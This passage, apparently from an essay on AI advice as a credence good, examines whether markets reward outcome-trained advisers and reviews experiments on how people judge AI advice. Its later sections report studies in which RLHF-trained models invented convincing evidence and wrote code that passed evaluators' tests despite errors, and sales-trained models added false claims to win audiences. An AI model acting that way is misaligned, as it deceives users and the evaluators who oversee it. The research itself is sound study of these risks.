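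Szech then lets doctors choose their success rate, and most of them choose a mediocre one even though a better one costs nothing. Suppose the best possible advice works 60% of the time and one of two sellers already offers it. If the other seller matches it, he earns 0.24 per potential customer, where 1 is what a success is worth to the customer. If he offers advice that works only 50% of the time, he earns 0.25. Fewer customers hear good reports about him, but fewer also hear good reports about both sellers, and those are the customers who make the sellers compete on price. The better seller also earns more, 0.30 instead of 0.24. With more sellers, one offers the best advice and all the others choose 50%.

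This result depends on how naive the buyers are and on sellers being free to set prices. If a regulator fixed the price, every seller would offer the best quality. If sellers of AI advice all charged about the same price, they would have less reason to offer mediocre quality than the doctors in Szech's model do.

The model also suggests that a good seller may not want buyers to know more. A doctor who cures 60% of his patients gains nothing by publishing that figure, because patients who have heard a good report already believe he never fails. McGuire (1983) reached a similar conclusion from a different model, in which patients learn about a physician only from their own treatment and come to trust those who have served them well. In that model, too many incompetent physicians stay in practice, and even the most competent may oppose efforts to inform patients. An AI developer with loyal customers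 might also prefer that nobody compare AI advisers, even if its own would perform best.

### Products that disappear before their results arrive

The calculations so far assume that the systems stay the same while the owner collects her results, but AI products change much faster than she can collect them.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. By the time Epoch published its analysis in 2026, seventeen models had taken the lead since GPT-4, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change more than twenty times between the owner's decision and its result.

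The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the turnover. Epoch counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only clear differences counted. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a later change to a new statistical model, in November 2026, which could alter the figure. More importantly, a model that loses the lead usually stays on sale.

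How long customers can use a model is a better measure of how much they can learn about it. OpenAI publishes the dates when it will withdraw models from the service other companies use to build them into software. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months later. GPT-5.1 is due to last about as long. One version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months, still less than three years. If the owner had asked GPT-5 about her factory on the day it was released, she would not learn whether its answer was right until about twenty months after OpenAI had shut it down.

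She could write down the model's answer and score it later, but by then she could no longer buy that model or ask it new questions to see whether it had been lucky. Researchers have the same problem. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies as one of the downsides of retiring a model.

Old results still have some value, because buyers can judge the company as well as the product. People buy a new car partly because the maker's earlier cars were good. If a developer trained every generation of its AI on outcomes, a good record from 2026 would be some reason to trust its 2029 model. But the buyer would have to know that the training method had stayed the same and that the newer model was at least as good at the same task.

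Rapid progress also discourages buyers from waiting for evidence, since they would go without better models in the meantime. A new general-purpose model may give better advice than an older one that its developer carefully trained on outcomes, because it knows more and reasons better. A buyer who always chooses the newest model may therefore do quite well, but she gives developers no reason to train on outcomes.

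### When a better adviser pays for itself

A seller doesn't need every buyer to recognize quality. Some buyers are experts, and a few have enough results of their own to judge the advice. Premise 5 depends on how many of these buyers it takes to make better advice profitable.

*AI as a Credence Good*, by Zhang, Li and Bao, models two sellers who each choose whether to offer a basic AI or a more reliable one, and then set prices. The extra reliability is worth v to each user and costs the seller c per user. The reliable AI is also slower or less convenient, which reduces its value to each user by ℓ. Everyone notices the inconvenience, but only a share λ of users recognizes the extra reliability before buying. On average, the reliable AI therefore seems worth λv − ℓ more to users than the basic one.

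Users also prefer one seller over the other for reasons unrelated to quality, such as already knowing its interface. The parameter t measures the strength of these preferences, which let both sellers charge more than their costs.

If both sellers offer the basic AI, each earns t ÷ 2. If one of them switches to the reliable AI, its profit before any fixed cost is

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)² ÷ 18t.

This is more than t ÷ 2 exactly when λv > c + ℓ, meaning that the share of users who recognize the quality, times its value, exceeds the extra cost plus the inconvenience.

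Take v = 1, c = 0.2, ℓ = 0.1 and t = 1. It then pays to offer the reliable AI only if more than 30% of users recognize it as better, even if developing it costs nothing. The table shows the results at different levels of recognition when only one seller offers the reliable AI. The last two columns exclude the fixed development cost.

| Users who recognize quality | Price of reliable / basic AI | Reliable AI's market share | Seller's gain from switching | Society's gain |
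|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 / 1.10 | 45% | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 1.20 / 1.00 | 50% | 0 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.27 / 0.93 | 53% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1.43 / 0.77 | 62% | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The reliable AI benefits its users, and therefore society, even if nobody recognizes its quality, but users won't pay for a benefit they don't see. When half of all users recognize the quality, a seller will develop the reliable AI only if this costs at most 0.07, although society would gain from it at any cost up to 0.37. At costs between the two, both sellers offer the basic AI and neither has a reason to change, which Zhang, Li and Bao call the quality trap.

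More intense competition does not free the sellers from this situation. When users care less about which seller they use, t is smaller, but the 30% threshold does not depend on t. Halving t raises the seller's gain at 50% recognition only from 0.069 to 0.071.

The last row of the table shows that hidden quality explains only part of the trap. Even when all users recognize the better AI, its seller gains only 0.26 while society gains 0.42. Competition prevents the seller from charging for the full benefit, and users keep the rest. Companies in ordinary markets have the same difficulty recovering the cost of an improvement.

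Zhang, Li and Bao also let the better seller pay for truthful certification, which raises the share of users who recognize quality. The trap can still persist because certification costs money and some users do not understand it. Liability instead reduces the extra cost of offering the reliable AI. If the reliable AI saves its seller 0.1 per user in expected compensation, that extra cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the threshold drops from 30% to 20%. A minimum standard that forces both sellers to offer the reliable AI makes society better off only if developing it costs each of them less than 0.35.

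The model covers a single round of sales, so nobody in it learns from experience. Zhang, Li and Bao reply that repeated use may not help if users cannot tell when the AI was wrong. That is a fair point about the factory owner, but not about the bank, which has thousands of loans to learn from.

The assumption of a higher running cost fits outcome training less well, because once a developer has collected the results and trained on them, its AI need not be slower or more expensive to use than any other. If c and ℓ are both zero, there is no threshold, and the seller gains something as soon as anyone recognizes the quality, but it may not gain enough to cover the development cost. With 10% recognition and the other values unchanged, the seller could afford a development cost of only about 0.03, while society would benefit at any cost up to 0.52. For slow advice, the development cost includes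 years of collecting results, so this version of the model may describe the problem best.

### Sellers who care about more than sales

Premise 5, that sellers invest only in what buyers reward, is too strong as a description of people. In an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, some of the students who sold treatments were always honest, even though cheating paid better.

Kolstad (2013) found something similar when public report cards were introduced for heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. The report cards could change how many patients surgeons attracted or give surgeons new information about their own performance. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to the new information as to the profit incentive, so they evidently wanted to do good work for reasons other than profit.

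AI developers probably employ many people who feel the same way. But the surgeons could act on their pride because somebody had measured their results and told them. A developer whose advice takes three years to prove right or wrong doesn't get such a report unless it pays to collect the data, and a manager who asks for that money will have to justify the expense. Slow feedback therefore weakens both pride and profit as motives for good work.

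Sellers can also improve hidden quality by accident. Developers compete hard on programming and mathematics because buyers can check whether a program runs or a sum is right. If the same reasoning helps with business decisions, the business owner gets better advice even though no developer set out to improve it. It is uncertain how far these skills carry over to decisions with slow results. Such improvement is not outcome optimization, since nobody trained the AI on how its advice turned out, but it means that weak pressure to train on outcomes need not lead to bad advice.

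The premise does not apply to a company that builds an adviser for its own use. An investment firm that trains an AI to choose the firm's investments keeps the profit from better decisions and doesn't have to convince any customers. If outcome-optimized advisers for slow decisions are feasible, they may appear inside such firms before anyone sells them.

### The pressure that remains

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that one kind of pressure is weak. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it as early as rivals finish theirs. Most competitions reward all three to some degree, though one whose winner is chosen at random rewards none of them.

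If buyers of slow advice can't tell which AI will prove right, long-run accuracy does little to win them over. They can still see the price and whether a product is available yet. Outcome training costs money and takes years, so it puts a developer at a disadvantage on both. A developer that waits until 2029 for its results may find that its customers have already subscribed to something else.

Buyers also react to how good the advice looks, and sellers may compete hard on appearance even where they have little reason to compete on outcomes.

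Kokotajlo points out that, given enough time, small differences in performance and cost can outweigh differences in luck. If the owner and thousands of others each slightly favor the better adviser, its developer will slowly gain on the others. But this happens only if the developer keeps the same advantage for many years and can afford to wait that long for customers to notice.

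## Whether users can judge AI advice before the results are in

A firm's owner has to wait three years to learn whether her AI was right about the factory, but she can read its answer today. If good advice looked different from bad advice, she could compare the three systems and buy the best one before any results came in. The argument that sellers feel little pressure to train on outcomes therefore depends on its third premise, that buyers cannot judge the quality of advice by reading it.

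Researchers test this by giving people advice whose quality the researchers know. Some observe whether people follow the advice or pay for it, while others only ask how much people trust it. Payments and choices are better evidence about a market, because a developer earns nothing from trust that doesn't lead to a purchase.

### Guessing dots with a biased adviser

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested whether people can judge an algorithm by using it repeatedly. They recruited 1,263 Americans online and showed them 16 images, each with 942 to 3,084 dots. Participants had 60 seconds to guess the number of dots, too little time to count them. They then saw the image again with an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. A perfect guess earned 15 cents, and each dot of error cost 0.02 cents.

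The algorithm counted the dots in three small squares and scaled the result up to the whole image. All three squares came from the edges, but the dots were densest in the center, so its estimates were always too low. The first image had about 1,600 dots, and the algorithm estimated about 600.

In the basic version, participants never learned the right number. In every round, their revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first guesses. Even people whose first guess lay between the estimate and the truth moved toward the estimate, and so away from the truth. One participant wrote, "I quickly began to depend on the algorithm". Some noticed that its numbers seemed low, but another thought it was overestimating.

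Biermann and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was a credence good for its users, who could not assess its quality even after using it many times. Still, people had some reason to follow it. The typical first guess in the first round was only about 400, even further from the truth than the algorithm's 600. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revised version of the paper, reports that the algorithm did better than participants' first guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds.

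Participants also had little basis for judging the advice. Someone who guesses 900 and then sees an estimate of 600 learns that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but not which. The revised paper moves the claim about credence goods to an appendix and warns that the claim depends heavily on the task.

Still, the factory owner is in much the same position, because she can only compare the AI's answer with her own opinion. She could ask a second AI, but if the two disagreed, she wouldn't know which to believe, and if they agreed, both might have made the same mistake.

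### Explanations and correct answers

A chatbot usually explains its advice, but the dot-counting algorithm gave only a number, so the experiment's other versions are closer to what the owner would see. One group saw the three squares drawn on each image and read how the algorithm used them. Another learned the correct number after every round, and a third got both the explanation and the correct numbers.

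The table converts the results into factors. An error factor of 2 means that a guess was typically half or twice the true number.

| Help that participants received | Participants | Distance from the algorithm's estimate | Distance from the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 314 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Correct answer after each round | 312 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 313 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

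The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, so many of them probably understood that it was biased, but their guesses got worse. People can know that an estimate is too low without knowing how much to add, and participants who distrusted the algorithm had no better estimate to use instead.

The harm may be smaller than it appears in the table. Some participants entered absurd guesses, including zero, and those who had read the explanation did so more often. When Biermann and colleagues excluded all guesses below 100, the harm was smaller but still just statistically significant. In the revised paper, they claim only that the explanation did not improve people's guesses.

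An owner who reads her AI's reasoning might have the same difficulty. She may suspect that it was too optimistic about demand, but she still has to estimate demand. If her estimate is worse than the AI's, spotting the flaw leads her to a worse decision.

Showing people the correct answers was the only kind of help that clearly improved their guesses. This is the most important result for slow advice, because it shows what users lose when feedback is late. Participants who got this help saw 16 correct answers during the experiment, which took about 15 minutes. The owner, who makes one large decision a year, would see her sixteenth result 18 years after her first decision.

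Seeing the correct answers may not have taught people to judge the algorithm. Biermann and colleagues think the answers mainly gave people a better starting point for their own guesses. Participants were good at seeing that a new image had, say, twice as many dots as the last one, so once they knew the last number they could make a good guess. With this help, their first guesses beat the algorithm in 14 of 16 rounds, so they needed its advice less. To separate better guessing from better judgment of the algorithm, the experiment would have needed a group that saw the correct answers without any algorithm.

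The revised paper adds some evidence that users can tell good advice from bad. Another 302 participants got both kinds of help, but in every second round the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate. Final guesses were closer to its estimates in those rounds. Biermann and colleagues interpret this as people relying on the algorithm more when it was accurate. But someone who ignored the algorithm and guessed well would also have ended up close to its estimates in those rounds, so at least part of the effect may come from the participants' own skill.

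### Paying most for the worst forecasts

In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked people to buy advice, which the dot-guessers had received for free. In their first experiment, 311 students in Osaka saw 12-month share price charts for unnamed companies and forecast each price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one point for each percentage point of error.

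After ten forecasts, the students could buy advice and forecast the same ten prices again. One group could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, another the average forecast of 198 professional analysts, and a third the average forecast of 233 other students. Each participant bid between 0 and 10 points. The computer then drew a random price for each forecast, and participants who had bid at least that much got the advice and paid the drawn price. Since a higher bid didn't raise the price they paid, they did best by bidding what they thought the advice was worth.

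| Source of advice | Average bid | Improvement in forecasts made with advice | Change in earnings after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Other students | 3.02 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

All figures are in points per forecast. The order of the bids was the reverse of the order of the improvements, although the difference between the bids for the algorithm and the analysts was only marginally significant. Buyers lost money on all three sources, and for the algorithm, any bid above zero was too high on average.

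When the students first bid, they knew nothing about how well the advisers performed, so they could only go by the type of adviser. They then saw their scores and bid again for advice on ten new charts. The bids were in the same order, and buyers again paid too much.

The algorithm had learned from about 20 years of share prices, so it was in a loose sense an outcome-optimized adviser, but its forecasts were the worst of the three. A buyer who paid extra because an AI had learned from real results would have made a mistake here. However, share prices are hard to predict, and this result may not apply to factories.

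The losses were also small, since a point was worth 6 yen, and some students may have bought advice out of curiosity. Hanaki and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 201 participants, who first had to earn the points they could spend. They made 20 forecasts and could buy advice from either the algorithm or the analysts each time. After each forecast, all participants, including those who hadn't bought advice, saw the advice, the actual price and how following the advice would have changed their score.

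Buyers could hardly get more feedback than this. Yet bids fell by less than a point over the 20 rounds in the simplest estimates. The students also became better forecasters, so the advice helped them less. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm no longer improved their forecasts by a statistically significant amount, and those who bought its advice still lost money.

People bid similar amounts for the two kinds of advice in this experiment, so the earlier preference for the algorithm did not reappear. The finding that they overpaid for both is therefore more secure.

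Students did respond somewhat to quality. If the algorithm's advice had improved a student's earlier forecasts by one more point on average, she bid about 0.16 points more for the next piece of advice. That is only about a sixth of what the extra improvement would be worth to her if it continued. Some caution makes sense, because a few good forecasts may be luck. But even a seller whose customers see every result immediately might be paid for only a small part of the value of better advice.

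The corresponding effect for the analysts' advice was not statistically significant. Students also did not bid less after feedback showed that advice had cost more than it brought in. They seem to have considered whether their forecasts improved but not what the improvement cost.

Hanaki and colleagues also varied how much buyers knew about the adviser. Half of the participants read a detailed description, which for the algorithm covered the data it had learned from. The other half read only whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human expert. The detailed description did not raise bids. If business owners react the same way, a developer cannot expect to charge more just by telling them that it trained its AI on outcomes.

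Results can also drive people away from a good adviser. Hanaki and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes used it too little, even though it did better than people. Even the owner's best system is wrong 40% of the time, so if she reacts the same way, there is a substantial chance that her first result will put her off it.

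### An adviser that is right one time in five

The forecasters in Osaka had to notice differences of about one point in 20, which is hard. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used advisers that differed much more. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. They earned money for identifying the one who was telling the truth.

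Each participant judged five transcripts alone, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The guesses came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which picked the right contestant in 56% of the 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, an accuracy of 20%, 40% or 60%. Random guessing would achieve 33%. Some participants learned the AI's accuracy and others did not.

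The adviser that was 60% accurate helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy, and the 40% adviser made no significant difference. People who did not know the 20% adviser's accuracy followed it often enough to end up significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Telling them its accuracy prevented this harm.

So people failed to protect themselves from an adviser that was worse than chance. They had some chance to notice, because they had read the same transcripts as the AI and formed their own opinions first. But they did not learn whether any of its guesses were right, and there were only five cases.

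Participants who judged the 20% adviser's transcripts alone also did worse than chance. The researchers had chosen mostly transcripts that GPT-4 got wrong, and these may have misled people too. This selection makes it hard to compare the three advisers, but people who knew an adviser's accuracy can still be compared with people who didn't. The factory owner may be misled in the same way. If an AI makes a mistake because the wrong answer looks right, the person reading its advice is likely to find that answer convincing too.

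Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected the AI to do. People relied too much on the weaker advisers because they expected them to be more accurate than they were. The 60% adviser was about as accurate as they expected, so proving its accuracy did not make them rely on it more. The same was true of the good doctor in Szech's model.

Expectations can also be too low. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) with a lie-detecting algorithm that was right 67% of the time. Participants did not know this figure, and only a minority chose to use the algorithm, although it cost little or nothing. Those who used it almost always followed its advice. In both experiments, demand depended partly on what people believed about AI in general, and a single developer can do little to change those beliefs by improving its own product.

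### Medical and legal answers

Lie detection and stock forecasting produce short answers that are either right or wrong. The quality of advice about an illness or a legal dispute might be easier to judge, because the advice includes reasons and qualifications that a reader can examine.

Evidence from medicine suggests that users have trouble judging AI advice before the results are in. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 people rated medical answers from doctors and from an AI. Some of the AI's answers were accurate and others were not. Participants could not tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers slightly higher on average than the doctors' answers on every measure, including validity and trustworthiness, though these differences were not statistically significant.

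The accurate AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' answers on most measures, so readers may have noticed accuracy to some extent. But comparing each kind of AI answer with the doctors' answers doesn't show that readers could tell the two kinds apart. Even if they could, they still trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers.

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports a similar result for legal advice. People who did not know where the advice came from said they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. In a further experiment, participants told the two sources apart more often than chance would predict, though their accuracy was far from perfect. Recognizing an AI's style is a different skill from recognizing good advice.

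This preference would be a mistake only if the lawyers' advice was better, and people's willingness to act on advice doesn't show whether it was. The comparison may also have been unfair to the lawyers, who do not normally answer a legal problem in one paragraph. The researchers did not limit the length or complexity of the answers, so participants may have been responding to how the answers were written.

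Both studies recorded what people said about the advice, and nobody had to pay for it or bear the consequences of following it. Even the amount people will pay for advice is an imperfect guide to whether they follow it. In the first experiment by Hanaki and colleagues, students who bid more for advice did not follow it more closely. In the second, they bid about the same for the algorithm's forecasts and the analysts', but moved their own forecasts further toward the analysts'. High ratings for medical or legal answers may therefore not mean that people would pay for a subscription or do what the AI recommends.

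### How large a difference would have to be

None of these experiments measured the smallest difference in quality that users can notice. That difference is probably larger than the differences between the owner's three advisers. People accepted harmful advice from an AI that was right 20% of the time, and moved toward an estimate little more than a third of the true number. The owner's best adviser is right 60% of the time and the worst 50%.

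However, averages can hide a minority of users who judge advice well. A few of the dot-guessers worked out that the algorithm's numbers were too low. As in the model by Zhang, Li and Bao, better advice is profitable for a seller if enough users can recognize it, but the experiments do not measure what share of users can.

Experienced buyers seem the most likely to judge AI advice well, but there is little evidence about them. Among the students in Osaka, those who had traded shares bid less for the analysts' advice, while those who knew more about finance bid more. Neither trading experience nor financial knowledge predicted bids for the algorithm's advice, which was the worst value. Hanaki and colleagues also cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that experienced professionals rely less on algorithms than other people do. That would protect them from bad algorithms but also make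 it harder to sell them a good one.

Readers can catch some bad advice. If the AI leaves out the cost of the land or adds up the factory's expenses wrongly, the owner may well notice, and a system that did this often would lose her as a customer. Suppose she can spot one wrong answer in five by reading it. She would find a visible mistake in 8% of the outcome-optimized system's answers and 10% of the approval-optimized system's. To tell the systems apart by the usual statistical standards, she would have to read about 3,200 answers from each. She wouldn't have to wait three years for the results, but only a very large customer would read that many.

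Even this calculation overstates how well the owner can judge, because it assumes that the same share of each system's mistakes is visible. A developer can find visible mistakes more cheaply by having someone check the AI's reasoning than by training on outcomes. Outcome training is most useful for the mistakes that remain, such as an argument that seems sound but keeps leading to bad investments. The process-supervised system could therefore be right less often than the outcome-optimized one, 55% of the time rather than 60%, and still make fewer mistakes that the owner can see. If she chose by reading carefully, she would then pick the less accurate system.

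## The argument that competition favors AI that only appears effective

A buyer who cannot tell which adviser is right still has to choose one. The factory owner might choose by how well an answer reads, how sure it sounds or how far it agrees with the plan she already had. Sellers then compete on the qualities she uses to choose. If being right does little to improve her impression of an answer, a developer can win more customers by making its answers more appealing than by making them more accurate.

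Like the argument from weak pressure, this one implies that developers earn little by training AI on outcomes. But under weak pressure, a company whose staff care about good advice can spend money on it and lose few customers. If sellers compete hard on appearing effective, as this argument assumes, that company loses customers to rivals that spent the money on persuasion. Buyers could then get worse advice than they would from a monopolist whose staff took some pride in their work.

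### Paying for one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, the worker does more of it and spends less time on the others. For example, paying teachers by test scores may raise scores but leave pupils less curious. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

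Buyers of advice cannot easily follow that recommendation. A subscription resembles a fixed wage because it costs the same whether the advice is good or bad, but each customer's decision to renew works like a bonus. Nobody can commit thousands of customers to stop reacting to how an answer reads.

The bonus does harm only because the tasks compete for the worker's time. If drilling pupils for the test also taught them to think, the school could pay teachers for test scores and get both higher scores and better thinking.

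Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry about machine learning in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training tries many things and keeps what scores well, so it works best for goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Christiano expected quick measures to work well at first, then to drift away from what people want as systems become better at scoring well on them. He thought this would happen gradually across society rather than in one disaster.

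A developer can unintentionally produce an AI that only appears effective. For example, the developer may reward the answers that users liked, some of which were wrong but convincing. The research organization Forethought, in *The good, the bad and the ugly: AI impacts on epistemics*, imagines a company that trains an AI on something like its own profits without recognizing how this could bias what the AI tells people.

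### A client who wants seven perpendicular lines

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, looks at the same problem from the buyer's side. He discusses the plan to have AI do the research on making AI safe, but his reasoning applies to any mental work that clients could not do themselves. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, but the client doesn't understand.

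Wentworth thinks real clients often do worse than the client in the sketch, whose expert is at least competent and honest. A client who knows nothing about the subject may hire someone equally ignorant, or someone who delivers work that looks right to her but hides its problems, which Wentworth supposes is a lucrative strategy. The client and the expert may also both wrongly believe they have understood each other.

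In all these cases the client doesn't notice that anything went wrong, so she can't correct it. This is a serious problem because markets improve products largely by trial and error, as customers drop products that fail them and sellers learn from the loss. A client who can't see which advice failed her may instead drop the adviser that told her something unwelcome.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found. The reviewer argued that if checking were not generally easier, someone who had solved a hard problem would be no better at convincing others than someone who had not, but in practice they are better at it.

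The reply holds for advice whose value lies in its reasoning. The owner can use her own accounts to check a claim that a second factory would halve her transport costs, but not to check a forecast of demand. Wentworth's remedy is for clients to learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

### How a seller splits its effort

A small invented model shows how much depends on what buyers can see. A seller has one unit of effort to divide between real quality, q, and appearance, a. The buyer's impression of the product is

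w√q + (1 − w)√a,

where w is the weight that real quality has in her impression. The square roots mean that the first improvements are the most noticeable. A seller who wants to make the best impression adds effort to each until a little more would do equally well on either side, which happens when

q ÷ a = (w ÷ (1 − w))².

The seller divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the split is more uneven than the weights themselves. If quality makes up a fifth of the buyer's impression, the seller puts only about a seventeenth of their effort into it.

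| Weight of quality in the buyer's impression (w) | Effort spent on quality | Impression lost by a seller who spends everything on quality | Effort spent on quality if appearance depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 3% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 76% | 58% |

The third column measures how tempted sellers are to work on appearance. An honest seller who ignores appearance makes almost as good an impression as his rivals when buyers can judge quality well, but a quarter of the impression when they judge it badly.

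The last column changes one assumption, so that effort on appearance improves the buyer's impression more when quality is higher and not at all when quality is zero. The impression becomes w√q + (1 − w)√(qa). A clear explanation might work this way if the AI cannot explain well what it has not understood. The seller then puts more than half of its effort into quality even at w = 0.2, and would still put in half if buyers saw no quality directly. In that case, competition on appearance would give buyers better advice.

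The argument depends on whether a developer can make advice look good when it isn't. Some signs of quality, such as a confident tone or praise for the owner's plan, are easy to produce, while others, such as a calculation that she can repeat, are hard to fake.

In the model, a seller's best split of effort between quality and appearance does not depend on how hard sellers compete. If stronger competition doubles every seller's total effort, quality also doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12 at w = 0.2. Competition harms buyers only if the seller would have chosen to provide better quality without it. For example, a conscientious seller with secure customers might spend half of its effort on quality, and competition would cut that to 6%.

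Extra effort on appearance may also stop influencing buyers at some point. If that point is 0.1, the seller puts 0.1 into appearance and the other 0.9 into quality, even at w = 0.2. This is plausible for spelling and layout, which a chatbot can only improve so far. Flattery and persuasion probably leave more room for improvement, because a developer can adapt them to each user.

### Training on approval

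*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers better. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to finish training a chatbot. People judge the chatbot's answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and they then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

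Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, the model had to write a program. The researchers had noticed that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

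They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
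|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 30% → 48% |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite its errors. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazy.

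Wen and colleagues also ran the training with a reward for being correct. The model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This was a form of outcome training, although the outcomes were known immediately.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check an argument against the story and could reward it only for sounding right. The training code also cut the stories so short that the question-answering model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases.

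Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong the effect is in normal training.

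One of the original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the story was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

This flaw is informative about markets for advice whose results take time to appear. The reward model without the story resembles the factory owner, who has to react to an argument before anyone knows what demand will be, while the corrected version resembles a customer who can look up the facts. Approval went with accuracy only when the reward model had the story, much as the two versions of the effort-splitting model predict.

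The comparison fails in one respect because the question-answering model also lacked most of the story, so it had no accuracy to give up. A company that sells business advice could invest in making its advice accurate, and this experiment does not show that such a company would choose persuasion instead.

Wen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They mention a separate experiment in which a model trained on user votes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer, worse answers, but they do not count that as misleading people.

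### Training to win customers

Developers may also train directly on sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two texts at a time and chose one.

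In one form of training, each model learned to imitate the texts that most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked their texts against the source material for false claims. The table gives the results of training with comments.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before and after training |
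|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78.

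The best-known figures from this experiment are relative changes, which make small numbers look large. Qwen's 188.6% increase in disinformation, for example, was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts. The summary of the results also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

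Lying can explain little of the trained model's success in sales. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate was 5.9 points higher than an equal rival's would be. Even if every extra false pitch had turned a loss into a win, the other 5.6 points must have come from something else. Some of that may be exaggeration too mild for the checker to catch, such as a vague mention of "high-quality materials", and some may be better writing. For Qwen's social media posts, false claims could account for up to three points of the 7.5-point gain.

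Dishonesty seems to have been mostly a by-product of learning to sell, and Llama's false social media posts even became rarer. A company that trained its AI this way could therefore remove the false claims and keep most of the sales, but whether it would do so depends on who complains.

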